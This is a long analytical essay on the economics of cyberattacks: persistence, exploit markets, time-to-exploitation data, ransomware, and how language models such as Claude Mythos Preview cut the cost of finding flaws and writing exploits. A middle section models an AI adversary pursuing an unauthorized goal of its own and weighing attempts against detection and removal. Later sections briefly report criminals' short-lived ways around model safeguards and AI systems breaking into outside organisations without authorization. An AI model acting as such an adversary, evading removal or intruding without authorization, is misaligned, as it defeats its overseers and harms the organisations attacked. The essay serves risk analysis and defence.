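| Most attempts he will make | Chance of getting in | Average spending on attempts | Average profit after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $100 | −$9,100 |
| 10 | 18% | $915 | −$1,800 |
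| 100 | 87% | $4,300 | $29,000 |

An attack isn't worth starting for someone who will give up after one failure, but an attacker prepared to try a hundred times can expect a large profit. To keep the persistent attacker's overall chance of success to 2%, the defender would have to reduce the chance per attempt from one in 50 to about one in 5,000. A defence that looks excellent in a single test can therefore be poor against repeated attempts.

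Persistence doesn't make every attack worthwhile. If a success brought in only $4,000, less than its average cost of $5,000, more attempts would mean larger losses. In this model, persistence helps an attacker recover his preparation costs, but it can't make an attack profitable when the attempts themselves lose money. Such an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker values success at more than $5,000 for reasons other than the cash.

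### Human attackers who don't fit the profit model

Economic studies of attackers often leave out persistent ones. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) distinguish "general" attackers, who want to compromise as many systems as possible, from "dedicated" attackers, who aim at a particular system or network. A dedicated attacker may develop new attacks or look for other routes into the target, such as deceiving its staff. Allodi and Massacci model only general attackers because, they explain, nobody can predict a dedicated attacker's motive and target, and there is little or no data for testing a model of him.

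They also say that dedicated attackers launch relatively few attacks and mainly threaten organisations in industrial or espionage settings, which supports Herley's view that most users will never meet one. But their model leaves out dedicated attackers, so their finding that attackers prefer to do little work can't show that dedicated attackers are equally reluctant.

A recent paper puts both kinds of attacker into one model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve employees writing in a personal capacity, consider many financial AI agents that run on the same underlying AI model. An attacker can strike the shared model, which harms every agent, or a single easier target. His payoff is

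λ × expected harm − cost of the attack − expected penalty

where λ measures how much he values harm. A thief has a low λ and fears punishment. A saboteur or a hostile state may have a high λ and little to fear.

Suppose an attack on the shared model does one unit of harm per agent, and an attack on the single target does five units in total. Attacking the shared model takes an extra 100 units of effort and expected penalties. An attacker who weights harm at λ = 1 prefers the shared model only if more than 105 agents use it, while one with λ = 100 prefers it if more than six do. As effort and penalties rise, the first attacker gives up on the shared model long before the second does.

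Nagaraj and Lee conclude that cost reduces ordinary attacks on the shared model but doesn't remove the most dangerous ones. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. If there is at least a 1% chance that a harm-seeking attacker causes a catastrophe, all of the worst 1% of outcomes are catastrophes, and even deterring every thief doesn't change the average.

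This follows almost directly from assuming that such an attacker exists and has a fixed chance of striking. Elsewhere in the same model, a higher cost of attack can reduce that chance. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 and no other outcome causes a loss of more than 1. If the chance of catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.1%, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes falls from 100 to at most about 11. Raising the cost of attack can therefore reduce even the worst risks, provided the harm-seeking attacker responds to cost at all.

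Their point about evidence is harder to answer. Thieves cause most recorded incidents, so a long history of small, manageable losses is weak evidence of what an attacker who wants to cause harm would do. The same is true of the low yearly rate of serious harm to ordinary people, which reflects the attackers they have faced so far.

### What the argument needs to assume about AI

The attackers in Nagaraj and Lee's model are people or states that use AI. Extending the argument to an AI adversary, which pursues an unauthorized goal of its own, requires three premises:

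- Each attempt costs the AI little compared with what it would gain.
- Repeated attempts eventually succeed.
- The AI has no budget or penalty that makes it stop before then.

How cheap an attempt must be depends on the value of success. If each attempt in the worked example cost $2,000 instead of $100, a success would cost $100,000 on average, twice what it brings in. An AI with a goal other than money might still consider that worthwhile, but it would have to obtain the $100,000 or the computing time it would buy.

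Whether repeated attempts succeed depends on how the attempts are related. The 87% in the table is right only if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. If 2% instead means that one system in 50 has a certain flaw, an attacker who tries the same attack a hundred times on one system still has only a 2% chance of getting in. An attacker who varies his methods or learns from failure can do better. *Introduction to Network Protection* (2005), a chapter written for people who run networks, describes protection as lasting only until attackers learn enough to break it. The defences in Yudkowsky's seven keys are also related, but this helps the attacker, because one discovery can defeat several layers together.

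An AI may have limited means even if it places unlimited value on its goal. With $1,000 to spend at $100 an attempt, it gets ten attempts and an 18% chance of success. If every failed attempt in the example also carried a 10% risk of detection and removal, even an attacker with an unlimited budget would succeed only about 17% of the time. Removal ends the campaign whether or not the AI minds being removed, but the threat of removal deters the AI from starting only if it wants to avoid removal.

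## Whether real attackers behave as the profit argument says

If an attack takes money and effort to build, criminals should use only a small share of the attacks available to them. Researchers can best check this prediction for software vulnerabilities, the flaws in programs that let an attacker break in. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Every published vulnerability has its own number, and the traces of an attack often show which one the attacker tried to use.

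### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the fixed cost of an exploit. Writing a reliable one takes skilled labour, and the attacker pays for it before he has a single victim. Running it afterwards costs little, but it loses value as people update their software. An exploit that works on a share θ of N computers at first still works on

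N·θ·e^(−λt)

of them after time t, where λ is the rate at which owners install the fix. If 90% of owners do so within six months, an exploit that began with a million vulnerable machines has 100,000 left. At some point the attacker has to decide whether to build a new one. In the model, he waits for a time

T* = (1/δ) · log[C/r − M·δ/(λ + δ)]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, M is the number of machines the new exploit can reach that his old ones couldn't, and δ measures how much he prefers money now to money later. C/r is the number of machines he has to exploit to recover his cost. For example, an exploit that costs $3,000 and earns one cent per machine has to reach 300,000 machines. He waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less if it earns more per machine or reaches more new machines. If the cost falls to almost nothing, he has no reason to wait,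 and the model becomes the worst-case threat model.

Allodi and colleagues predicted from the profit argument that mass attackers would use only one vulnerability per version of a program, since a second would mostly give access to machines that the first already opens. They also predicted that these attackers would favour vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit and would be slow to adopt new ones.

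The data came from more than a million computers whose owners shared records with Symantec, a large antivirus company. It had 2,324,500 rows, each describing a pair of successive attacks on similar machines and the time between them. These rows are the two million attack signatures mentioned in the paper's subtitle. There were only 1,573 distinct signatures, which are the patterns Symantec's software uses to recognise attacks. The researchers dropped 112 because they matched more than one vulnerability. The 2015 version of the study, by Allodi and Massacci, covered 120 vulnerabilities in 48 programs.

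The first prediction held fairly well. In all four categories of software, the second attack usually used the same vulnerability as the first. The model predicts that attackers who switch will move to a different version of the program more often than to a second vulnerability in the same version. They did so for browser plug-ins. For server software the two kinds of switch were about equally common, and for productivity software there were no switches to compare.

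Internet Explorer went against the prediction, because attackers used a second flaw in the same version more often. A single pair of vulnerabilities in version 7 caused the reversal. The published exploit for one was a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no effort to write. Allodi and colleagues found this explanation only after seeing the result, so it supports the model less than a successful forecast would. Still, it fits the model, and it shows that attackers will use a second flaw when doing so takes almost no extra work.

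The evidence for the second prediction is indirect. After controlling for other factors, about 37% fewer machines received a given pair of attacks when the second vulnerability in the pair was easy to exploit. The researchers take this as support because an exploit that costs less to develop needs fewer victims to be profitable. The result does not directly show that attackers pick easy vulnerabilities more often than hard ones.

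The evidence that attackers are slow to adopt new exploits is clearer. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, a working paper on the same data, Allodi, Massacci and Williams estimated that new vulnerabilities took more than two years to overtake old ones in the attacks that machines received, and three to four years to replace them completely.

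The model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. With over two million rows, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that the effects are large. Among other explanations for the pattern, the researchers consider a shortage of people able to write exploits, but they doubt it because many sellers compete in criminal markets. Symantec could also record only attacks that its software recognised. If it took longer to recognise new exploits than old ones, attackers would look slower than they were.

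Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that thieves who attack chip-and-PIN cards rapidly update their few methods. The slow pattern applies to people who attack computers in bulk over the Internet.

### Inside a criminal market

Few of these mass attackers write their own exploits. Many buy or rent them, which gives researchers a chance to see the fixed cost. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian online market that he calls RuMarket to protect his anonymity. According to his *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), his team first got in by registering in 2011. After Russian police arrested a prominent member in 2013, the administrators removed inactive users, and the team had to spend more than six months building a reputation on related forums to get back in.

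Many cybercrime markets exist mainly to cheat would-be criminals. But RuMarket's administrators punished cheats, and most sellers used an escrow service, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. Allodi found that between July 2010 and April 2017, sellers there offered 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, in 38 packages of three types.

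| Type of package | Packages | Average price | Price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, rented for about three weeks | 6 | $694 | $150–$2,000 |
| Malware with an exploit built in | 6 | $1,735 | $420–$4,000 |
| Exploit sold on its own | 26 | $2,973 | $100–$8,000 |

An exploit kit runs on a web server and attacks the computers of people whom a criminal redirects there. Its seller maintains it and hides it from antivirus software. Renting a kit therefore spares each criminal most of the fixed cost of an attack and leads many criminals to use the same few exploits. This may help explain why, in research that Allodi cites, 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for about 90% of attacks.

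New exploits reached the market slowly. Half of them came at least 175 days after the previous new exploit for the same company's software. The median exploit arrived 93 days after its vulnerability was published, and the median for kits was 294 days. However, the delay was shrinking by roughly 30% a year.

Allodi then compared the market with Symantec's records of attacks on a large scale, using the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. For 66 of these exploits, Symantec had recorded attacks on the vulnerability in question. Three things predicted this:

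- When the number of replies to a seller's advertisement doubled, the odds of mass use roughly doubled.
- When the price of the package doubled, the odds roughly halved.
- Attackers had used 93% of the exploits for the most severe vulnerabilities, compared with 62% of the others.

If an exploit starts with the average chance of mass use, 85%, doubling its price halves the odds, which lowers that chance only to about 73%. The profit argument predicts a drop, but the study shows only a correlation. Buyers may discuss an exploit because it already works well, and a seller may charge more for one he offers to few people. The sample is also small and comes from one market, which did not specialise in targeted attacks.

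### How many vulnerabilities attackers use, and how soon

The market data end in 2017. More recently, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, combined public records of attacks from several sources. They found evidence of exploitation for 3,690 of the 418,263 numbered vulnerabilities in a database, or about 0.9%.

Other lists of exploited vulnerabilities give similar shares. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the catalogue kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has 1,513, and a broader one from the company VulnCheck has 4,599. These are 0.4% and 1.1% of the same total. The share is higher for widely used software. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), 13 of 600 vulnerabilities (about 2%) from Microsoft's monthly updates were in CISA's catalogue.

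These are all minimum figures. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that a vulnerability's absence from CISA's catalogue does not prove that nobody has exploited it. Allodi cites an older estimate of about 15%, which differs too much from the others to treat any single percentage as settled. Even so, most vulnerabilities go unused by every one of these counts, as the profit argument predicts.

The evidence on speed is less favourable to the argument. For vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation after publication, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median gap of 298 days between the two. But this figure combines vulnerabilities of all ages, and most of the exploitation dates are when somebody added the vulnerability to a catalogue, which may be long after the first attack.

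The results look very different when vulnerabilities are grouped by year of publication. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a median time to exploitation of nearly 550 days for those published in 2019–2021, and of 3 to 11 days, depending on severity, for those published in 2024–2026. Part of this drop is an artefact, because the data end on 1 July 2026 and leave out recent vulnerabilities that will be exploited later. A vulnerability published in January 2026, for example, could not show a delay of more than six months. But other evidence also suggests that attackers move quickly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 138 vulnerabilities published and exploited in 2023, which found an average time to exploitation of five days. In 97 of the 138 cases, attackers exploited the flaw before it was public or fixed.

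Recent attackers therefore still seem selective, though at least some no longer seem slow. This doesn't yet refute the work-averse model, which is about when mass attackers replace one exploit with another. A spy or a ransomware group may use a new flaw within days while most criminals keep renting old exploits for years. To settle the question, we would need records from the 2020s like Symantec's earlier ones, showing how many machines each exploit hit and for how long.

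### Cybercrime as a business

The profit condition describes one attack at a time and does little to explain how a type of crime begins or why it stops growing. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues address these questions by treating criminals as entrepreneurs. They ask what infrastructure a crime needs, what keeps newcomers out, how the crime can grow and what eventually limits it.

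RuMarket illustrates several parts of the framework. Its entry checks were a barrier, since a newcomer needed contacts or months of work to get in. Exploit kits made it possible to scale, because one seller could equip many attackers. Money mules were the bottleneck in the theft of bank passwords, as Florêncio and Herley argued. A crime reaches saturation when further growth is no longer profitable, for example because too many criminals are competing for the same victims.

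Criminals also have trouble raising money. The researchers note on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that a malware gang can't attract venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. A gang may therefore pass up an attack that would be profitable in the long run because it can't afford the upfront cost.

Labour is another constraint. *Crime is boring* describes how much of cybercrime is tedious maintenance, such as keeping servers running, and how the people who do it burn out and withdraw their services. Herley's formula can include their wages in C, but because it covers a single attack, it doesn't account for the chance that the whole service may close because its administrator is tired of the work.

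The framework helps explain why a crime can stay small for years and then expand quickly. Once criminals remove the bottleneck, the same skills and tools earn them far more. The researchers give ransomware as an example of a crime that could grow into a serious problem.

### Ransomware and hacking to order

Ransomware is also the most obvious evidence against Herley's view in the early 2010s that mass attacks earn little and few people ever face targeted ones. Ransomware groups first infected computers in bulk and asked each owner for a modest sum. Later they targeted particular firms and demanded far more. Lusthaus (2025) describes two of these groups, DarkSide and REvil, as highly professional organisations. In 2021 DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and REvil attacked the software company Kaseya.

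Choosing victims can pay. Suppose breaking into a firm takes $50,000 of work and one attempt in ten leads to a ransom of $2 million. The average gain is $200,000 per attempt, four times the cost. If the attacker instead had to sell stolen files for $100,000, the average gain would be only $10,000, and he would leave the firm alone even though its defences were the same.

The profit argument predicts the shift to firms once attackers can make victims pay directly. The shift also fits Herley's account of which victims a targeted attacker should choose, since firms hold far more money than most individuals and outsiders can easily see how large they are. But the theory did not predict when the shift would happen. Anyone who expected cybercriminals' incomes to stay as small as they were in 2010 would have badly underestimated the danger to firms.

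Some criminals also break into accounts for hire, targeting whichever person the customer names. This is harder to fit into Herley's advice, which treats most email accounts as safe from individual attention because they contain little a thief can sell. A hired attacker profits from the customer's fee, even if the account contains nothing valuable. A jealous former partner, for example, may pay for access to an account that no thief would want. The profit condition still holds, since the attacker needs to make a profit, but the value of an account's contents no longer shows whether its owner is safe.

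The two cases count against particular estimates of what attackers can earn and from whom, but they don't refute the underlying theory. They do make its practical advice less durable, because a defender who neglects an attack that nobody can make money from has to keep checking whether that is still true.

### What the data miss

Estimates of criminal income often start from victims' losses, which surveys measure badly. Suppose a survey asks 5,000 American adults what they lost to cybercrime, and one of them wrongly answers $50,000. That answer adds $10 to the average and, scaled up to 269.8 million adults, $2.7 billion to the national total. Mistakes in the other direction can't cancel it, because respondents can't report negative losses. Inflated totals make attacks look more profitable than they are, which could lead a researcher to think that criminals are passing up profitable attacks.

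Records of attacks have the opposite weakness, since they leave out attacks that nobody detected. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study that searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone published them. Those attacks went on for an average of 312 days before publication, after which the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Careful attackers may therefore stay out of the data for most of a year, and the evidence that attackers are lazy and selective comes mainly from mass attackers, who are fairly easy to detect.

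Even records of detected attacks can be mislabelled, and the errors could be large enough to change whether attackers look fast or slow. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first count, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were actually the dates on which somebody had published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of exploited vulnerabilities from 5,620 to 3,574, and the number apparently exploited before publication from 458 to 86. In another catalogue, 11% of entries carried the vulnerability's publication date in place of a listing date. Including these entries more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities that seemed to have been exploited early.

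### What would count against the theory

No evidence can refute a theory that explains every attack as profitable and every absence of attacks as a lack of profit. The problem is worse if profit can include anything the attacker values. Allodi and colleagues allow revenue in their model to include admiration on hacker forums, which nobody can measure well enough to show that an attack made a loss.

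To test the theory, researchers need to estimate costs and gains independently of the attacks they want to explain, for example from market prices. Suppose mass attackers began to replace working exploits within days of each new publication. If exploits still cost as much as before and earned no more per victim, Allodi and colleagues' model would be wrong, because it predicts that attackers would wait. If exploits had become much cheaper, the model would predict this faster replacement. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the recent figures on speed without matching data on costs.

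Financial records seized from criminal groups would allow another test. One group losing money would prove little, because firms of every kind fail. But if many groups knew they were losing money and carried on for years with no prospect of profit, that would be strong evidence against the claim that profit limits them.

Ransomware could provide the clearest test of the profit argument. If better backups or a legal ban made most firms stop paying, the argument implies that ransomware groups would attack fewer firms or find another way to make money from them. If they instead kept attacking just as many firms for years, with no other income from the attacks and no sponsor, the argument would be wrong about the criminals it was meant to describe.

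## Whether AI makes it cheap to attack a single target

Most criminals reuse old exploits and leave most people alone, because writing an exploit, researching a victim and composing a convincing message all take skilled labour. If AI can do this work cheaply, criminals can afford to target ordinary people individually, and an AI adversary can make many attempts against a single chosen target.

### Many victims or much effort on each

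Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that attackers have had to choose between spending heavily on one valuable target, such as a bank, and using the same attack on millions of people. Ransomware, for example, usually locks every file on every infected computer because almost everyone wants their files back, although many victims would pay more to protect something else. Tailoring the attack to each of a million computers would have cost far too much.

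Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could remove the choice, because they can read unfamiliar files and act on them without a person's attention. Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to use them both to tailor attacks to each victim and to look for flaws in programs with few users. Their formula for the value of an attack covers both:

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit)

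Suppose an exploit earns 20 cents per user. A program with ten million users brings in $2 million, which easily covers a development cost of $500,000. A program with 10,000 users brings in $2,000, so even if an exploit for it costs only $20,000, the attacker loses $18,000. These users are safe only because there are so few of them, and they lose that protection if a model can do the work for $500, because the attacker then makes $1,500.

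The researchers tried this on 200 add-ons for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. A model flagged 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. They thought this was still too expensive for criminals, since even companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 for a report of this kind of flaw. The $270 also excludes the cost of checking the model's claims. If an expert had spent an hour on each of the 54 at $50 an hour, the checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model.

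Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but that helps only if somebody fixes them. When the researchers reported their findings to the add-ons' developers, only one replied and issued a fix.

### What it costs to read a victim's files

To measure the cost of tailoring attacks, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, a failed American energy company. They compared language models with an older Google tool that firms use to find secrets in their own files.

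The older tool searched the whole collection for about $1.50. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, and over 95% of the items it flagged were passwords. An attacker would have paid at least 40 times as much to find about twice as many. The researchers calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40 or a credit card number more than $4.48, assuming that removing the false finds cost nothing. These values apply only to this collection. The emails are more than 20 years old, and people now email passwords much less often.

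Even $60 is expensive for a mass attack. It is about a hundredth of a cent per email, four times the most that Herley's spammer could afford to spend personalizing one. In 2025, models were cheap enough to search a victim's files after a break-in, but too expensive to replace ordinary spam.

A stronger model correctly inferred from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a coworker, which the older tool couldn't do at all. A blackmailer could make such a victim pay him directly, as in ransomware. But running this model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

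Another test searched a million images from the public web at about a cent each. The model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, and a manual check confirmed 12. The search cost about $830 per confirmed image, which the researchers did not consider worthwhile, but they expected prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in the password test, cost less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 had cost at its launch and was better at finding passwords. If the image search became a hundred times cheaper, each confirmed image would cost about $8.

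### Rare targets when failures are cheap

A hundredfold fall in the cost of an attack would greatly weaken the protection people get from being hard to pick out. In Herley's model, an attacker needs signs that are about T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. Here d is the density of viable targets, and T is the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even, which equals the cost of an attack divided by the gain from a success.

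As an illustration, take an attack that brings in $2,000 when it succeeds, in a population where one person in 10,000 is viable. At $100 per attack, the attacker needs one success in 20, so T/d is 500. At $1 per attack, he needs only one success in 2,000:

T/d = (1/2,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 5

A sign as informative as a positive mammogram, which has a ratio of about 14.5, would be useless if each attack cost $100 but more than good enough if each cost $1. At 20 cents per attack, T/d falls to 1, and the attacker needs no signs because he breaks even by attacking everybody.

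The table uses Herley's method to find the most profitable cut-off for the same invented attack. It assumes that the attacker's score ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time.

| Cost per attack | Required ratio (T/d) | People attacked per million | Victims per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | 7 | 0.5 |
| $10 | 50 | 1,090 | 10 |
| $1 | 5 | 36,400 | 51 |
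| $0.20 | 1 | 182,500 | 82 |

Cutting the cost of an attack from $100 to $1 increases the number of victims more than ninetyfold, even though the attacker is no better at recognising them and their defences are no weaker. The additional victims were always worth attacking but looked like everyone else, such as a bookkeeper who can approve large payments in a firm that outsiders have no reason to notice. A criminal couldn't afford to try every bookkeeper in the country to find her at $100 per attack, but at $1 he can afford 1,999 wrong guesses for each right one.

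These figures assume that the gain stays at $2,000 as the number of attacks grows. But rival criminals would compete for the same victims, and stolen goods would become cheaper, as stolen passwords did. Defenders are also much more likely to notice an attack on 36,400 people than one on seven. The $1 must also cover everything the attacker does before he learns whether a target is viable. If one step still takes a person ten minutes, the cost is above $1 at any normal wage.

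### What models could do by 2026

Carlini and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that language models were not yet as capable as human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so they expected the models to be of little help to sophisticated attackers who pursue a single valuable target. That assessment is out of date, because less than a year later Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called a new model from the AI company Anthropic "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

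In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn a known crash in the Firefox browser into a working exploit. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials (72.4%), while Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two (less than 1%). The test was easier than a real attack because somebody had already found the crash and Anthropic had removed several of the browser's defences. Nobody outside the company had replicated the result.

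Other tests showed a smaller advantage or a much lower success rate. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on flaws in real software. The website Live in the Future describes a broader test with roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview took full control of a program's execution in ten cases, and the best earlier models did so in one each. So the model was very good at exploiting a flaw it had been given but rarely gained full control in a broad search.

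Anthropic expects writing exploits to require significantly less expertise as models this capable become more widely available. At first, the company gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview. Criminals without access to such a model could not get its results at the prices Anthropic reported.

### What the reported costs include

The table gives figures from Anthropic's tests, some of them as reported by news sites. The costs are for running the models.

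| Task | Date | Reported cost | Costs or conditions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 2,849 smart contracts for unknown flaws (Anthropic) | October 2025 | $3,476 for two flaws, with exploits | Converting the simulated takings into cash |
| About 1,000 runs on one part of the OpenBSD operating system (Live in the Future) | 2026 | Under $20,000 for several dozen flaws | Turning the flaws into attacks |
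| Writing an exploit from a known Linux flaw (Help Net Security) | 2026 | Under $2,000 | Finding the original flaw |
| Writing exploits for published Microsoft flaws | June 2026 | Under $2,000 each | Finding the flaws, and staff time |

The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that Mythos Preview produced exploits for 18 of 21 flaws, the first in 31 minutes, and that Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Defenders who use such ratings to decide which flaws can wait may therefore be relying on outdated assumptions about how much work an exploit takes.

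Failed runs can add a lot to the cost of an attack. Each OpenBSD run cost about $20, so counting only a successful run puts the cost of finding a flaw at $20. If the thousand runs found 40 flaws, each flaw cost about $500. If each of the three failures in the Microsoft test cost $2,000, including them raises the average cost per working exploit from $2,000 to about $2,300. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be serious.

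Human checking matters more for finding flaws than for writing exploits. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, but a model's report of a flaw may be wrong. According to the headline of the Help Net Security article, no person had checked most of the bugs that Mythos Preview found.

An exploit for $2,000 isn't far cheaper than what criminals were already paying. Sellers on RuMarket charged an average of $2,973 for an exploit sold on its own, though they could spread their development costs over several buyers. The saving in time is much greater. The median exploit on that market appeared 93 days after the flaw became public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that work that had taken weeks now takes hours. If 90% of owners install a fix within six months, and the same share of the remaining machines is fixed each day, about 31% of machines are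 still vulnerable after 93 days, compared with about 99% after one day. An exploit that is ready after one day is therefore worth more than three times as much to a mass attacker.

The smart-contract test, on programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, comes closest to measuring whether an attack would be profitable. The two exploits would have taken $3,694, only $218 more than the cost of the search. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* puts the cost at $1.22 per contract. The average gain was about $1.30, a profit of eight cents per contract. If the cost had been 10% higher, the search would have lost money, and with only two successes, luck could easily have decided whether it made a profit. Even so, a human expert who charged $100 per contract would have cost almost $285,000 to find the same $3,694.

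Spending $2,000 to attack a stranger with $500 in the bank would lose money, but it is a minor expense when the target is a firm that might pay a $2 million ransom. In the earlier example of repeated attempts at one target, an attacker who spent $10,000 on preparation and gave up after ten failures lost an average of $1,800. If AI cut the preparation cost to $2,000, he would gain an average of about $6,200.

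### What criminals have done with AI

If these savings were already transforming crime, criminals would probably be discussing and selling the methods. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) looked for such activity on cybercrime forums and found little disruption up to the end of 2025.

They searched a database of underground forums for terms related to AI and kept 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these threads into topics. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads in detail, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The whole database holds roughly 100 million posts, and the University of Strathclyde's announcement presented that figure as the number analysed.

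A language model had selected 2,603 of the 3,203 threads because they seemed to be about writing software with AI. The other 600 came from random samples, half of them balanced by topic. AI coding therefore makes up a much larger share of the detailed sample than of the forums as a whole, which should have made successful uses easier to find. Yet Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and no sign that beginners were using one to make working attack tools. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on ordinary coding.

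AI helped most in schemes that were already highly automated and earned little from each victim or page view. People used it to fill websites with text that attracts advertising money, to run fake social-media accounts and to keep up conversations in romance scams. Even these uses took a lot of human work, and more scams did not always bring more income. Some forum users complained that potential victims had become warier or were turning to chatbots instead of scammers for companionship.

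Safeguards on commercial models also made AI harder for criminals to use. From late 2024, forum users reported that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually worked for a week or less. They could run freely available models on their own machines, but these were slower and less capable. Several sellers offered chatbots supposedly built for crime, but the apparent makers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

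Hughes and colleagues think AI made little difference because most criminals weren't held back by a lack of technical skill. They could already use ready-made scripts, and their harder problems were running a business, avoiding detection and getting paid. This fits the profit argument, which implies that making one step cheaper does little if another step is the bottleneck.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it can't show what closed groups, professional gangs or states were doing. Criminals who had found a profitable use for AI might also have kept it secret. The researchers reply that a successful method would normally lead to tools, guides or services for sale, and they found no such market.

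The threads end about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they don't cover any change in 2026. Later incidents in which AI systems broke into outside organisations without authorization are evidence of what the systems can do, but not that criminals have found a way to profit from it. Other evidence of criminal use is limited. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Attackers have become faster at exploiting new flaws, but many were already fast in 2023, so AI can't explain all of the change.

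The study is therefore good evidence that AI models from 2023 to 2025 did not transform ordinary cybercrime, but weak evidence about what criminals could do with models from 2026.

### Estimates of how much AI adds

Forum posts show what criminals talk about, but not how much damage AI adds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate this for nine kinds of attack. They multiplied four numbers:

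- how many attackers there are
- how often each one attacks
- how likely an attack is to succeed
- how much harm a success does

If AI raises each of the four factors by only 20%, the expected harm roughly doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07.

In the estimates published in December 2025, the best AI systems of the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by low-skilled attackers, since AI can help them research victims and write personal messages. For ransomware, the estimates showed more attackers and more successful attacks against small firms, but little change for large ones. They don't clearly show that AI lets ransomware groups move up to larger and better-defended targets.

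An increase was attributed to the greater risk of being caught and a shortage of the servers and other equipment that attackers need, never mainly to the number of attempts per attacker. That risk and that shortage would also limit an attacker with a single target.

Most of these estimates came from a language model. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other scenarios. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

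The method may also have caused some of the apparent decreases. Many of the starting estimates allowed for a small chance of enormous losses, which raises expected harm. The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges that left those losses out, so expected harm could fall even if AI made no attack less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The estimates are also based on AI as it was in late 2025. A recurring explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that AI couldn't yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits against large infrastructure. Anthropic's 2026 tests cast doubt on that explanation, so the estimates for the most demanding attacks are probably the most out of date.

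### Which costs have fallen

AI has made it cheaper to search through files and programs, tailor an attack to its victim and write exploits. Anthropic's tests provide direct evidence for searching and writing exploits, although the company was testing its own products. The evidence for tailoring comes from the email experiment and from the forum users who produce personal messages and fake voices for romance scams.

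Cashing out hasn't become cheaper to the same extent. In one 2025 test, Carlini and colleagues spent about $3 having a model set up a $500 transfer through a bank's website. A real thief would not have got the money, because the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before they pay anyone new. Hughes and colleagues found no market on the forums for AI services that help criminals cash out.

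A high cost of cashing out can cancel much of the saving from cheap attacks. If c is the cost of each attempt, m the cost of turning a success into money, G the gain and p the chance of success, an attack pays only if

p × (G − m) > c

In the example with a $2,000 gain and attacks that cost $1 each, the required ratio was 5. If the thief pays $1,000 of each success to mules and other helpers, the ratio rises to 10. If he pays them $1,900, it rises to 100, and most of the people exposed by cheap attacks are safe again. A fixed supply of mules would limit him even more strictly.

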